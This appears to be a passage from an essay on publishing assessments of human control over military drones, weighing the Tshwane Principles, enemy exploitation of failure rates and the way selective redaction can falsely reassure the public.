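Many failures of control are legal. The officers who skipped the second source, for example, may by luck have hit only lawful targets. But under the Tshwane Principles, a government may never cite national security to withhold information about serious violations of the law of armed conflict or gross violations of human rights. For lesser violations, the Principles set a strong presumption in favour of disclosure, and secrecy must not prevent accountability or deny victims a remedy. These rules also apply to suspected violations if the information would help to establish the truth, so a ministry couldn't wait for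 a conviction before disclosing them.

The principles cover the fact that a violation took place, its date, circumstances and causes, the units present, the people responsible, and the extent of their superiors' control. Victims' identities should also be public, subject to privacy. An assessor who suspects a serious violation should therefore describe the case separately from the table and pass the evidence to prosecutors.

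Disclosing the causes could still be dangerous. To explain what happened at the clinic, the assessor would have to reveal that jamming can block the Petrel's abort command. The principles don't appear to make an exception for this. Few ministries would publish such a weakness while the drone was in service, and a ministry could reasonably repair or ground it first and publish the cause a few weeks later. Delay would be much harder to justify if the ministry kept flying the drone, because civilians would remain exposed to a risk they hadn't been told about.

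### Enemies, rivals and false reassurance

Marijan warns that too much openness about how systems function could help someone poison the systems' data or interfere with them. Even a careful report might help an enemy learn when people are slow to intervene. For example, an enemy could use a finding that operators miss most errors between three and five in the morning to time an attack. The assessor can avoid this by publishing the yearly rate of missed errors and putting the hours in the annex.

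Publishing even a yearly failure rate carries some risk. If failures rise from 2% to 8% in the first year of heavy jamming, an enemy can conclude that the jamming works. It may already know this from watching where the drones go, in which case secrecy mainly keeps the force's own citizens uninformed. If the assessor has good reason to think the enemy doesn't know, a delay is justified, as long as the assessor gives cleared readers the figure at once and notes in the public report that a finding is missing. Too much secrecy also hurts the military. The Tshwane Principles mention that it hinders information-sharing between agencies and with allies, and a squadron can't prepare for a fault if the squadron that found it was forbidden to describe it.

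A related objection is that only open societies would publish, while their rivals stayed silent. Marijan notes that democracies tend to disclose more than authoritarian states. She also reports that powerful states have reasons to disclose anyway, such as gaining influence and drawing less open countries into exchanges of information. It's hard to know whether disclosures about human control would bring these benefits, since no country seems to have tried making them.

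A country has reason to publish the assessment even if its rivals publish nothing, because the assessment is mainly for its own citizens. British voters need it to judge whether British officers follow British rules, even if Russia says nothing about its drones. The United States has published its surveillance statistics since 2014 without waiting for China to do the same. The objection to publishing alone is much stronger for technical details, which a rival could use, than for a failure rate. Allies could also limit the bad publicity by publishing on the same day with the same method.

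People who want strict control worry instead that a heavily redacted report would falsely reassure the public. This can happen even if every cut is honest, because weaknesses are usually more sensitive than strengths. Suppose a secret report has 14 favourable findings and 6 critical ones, and officials remove 2 favourable findings and 5 critical ones, each for a sound reason. The public version then has 12 favourable findings and 1 critical one, which raises the favourable share from 70% to 92%.

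Asterisks alone wouldn't correct that impression, because they don't show whether a removed finding was favourable or critical. The cleared reviewer should publish the share of each kind that officials removed, which here is 14% of the favourable findings and 83% of the critical ones. The assessor should also base the public verdict on all 20 findings. If the ministry blocks even these percentages, the assessor should print "no public verdict possible" instead of a pass.
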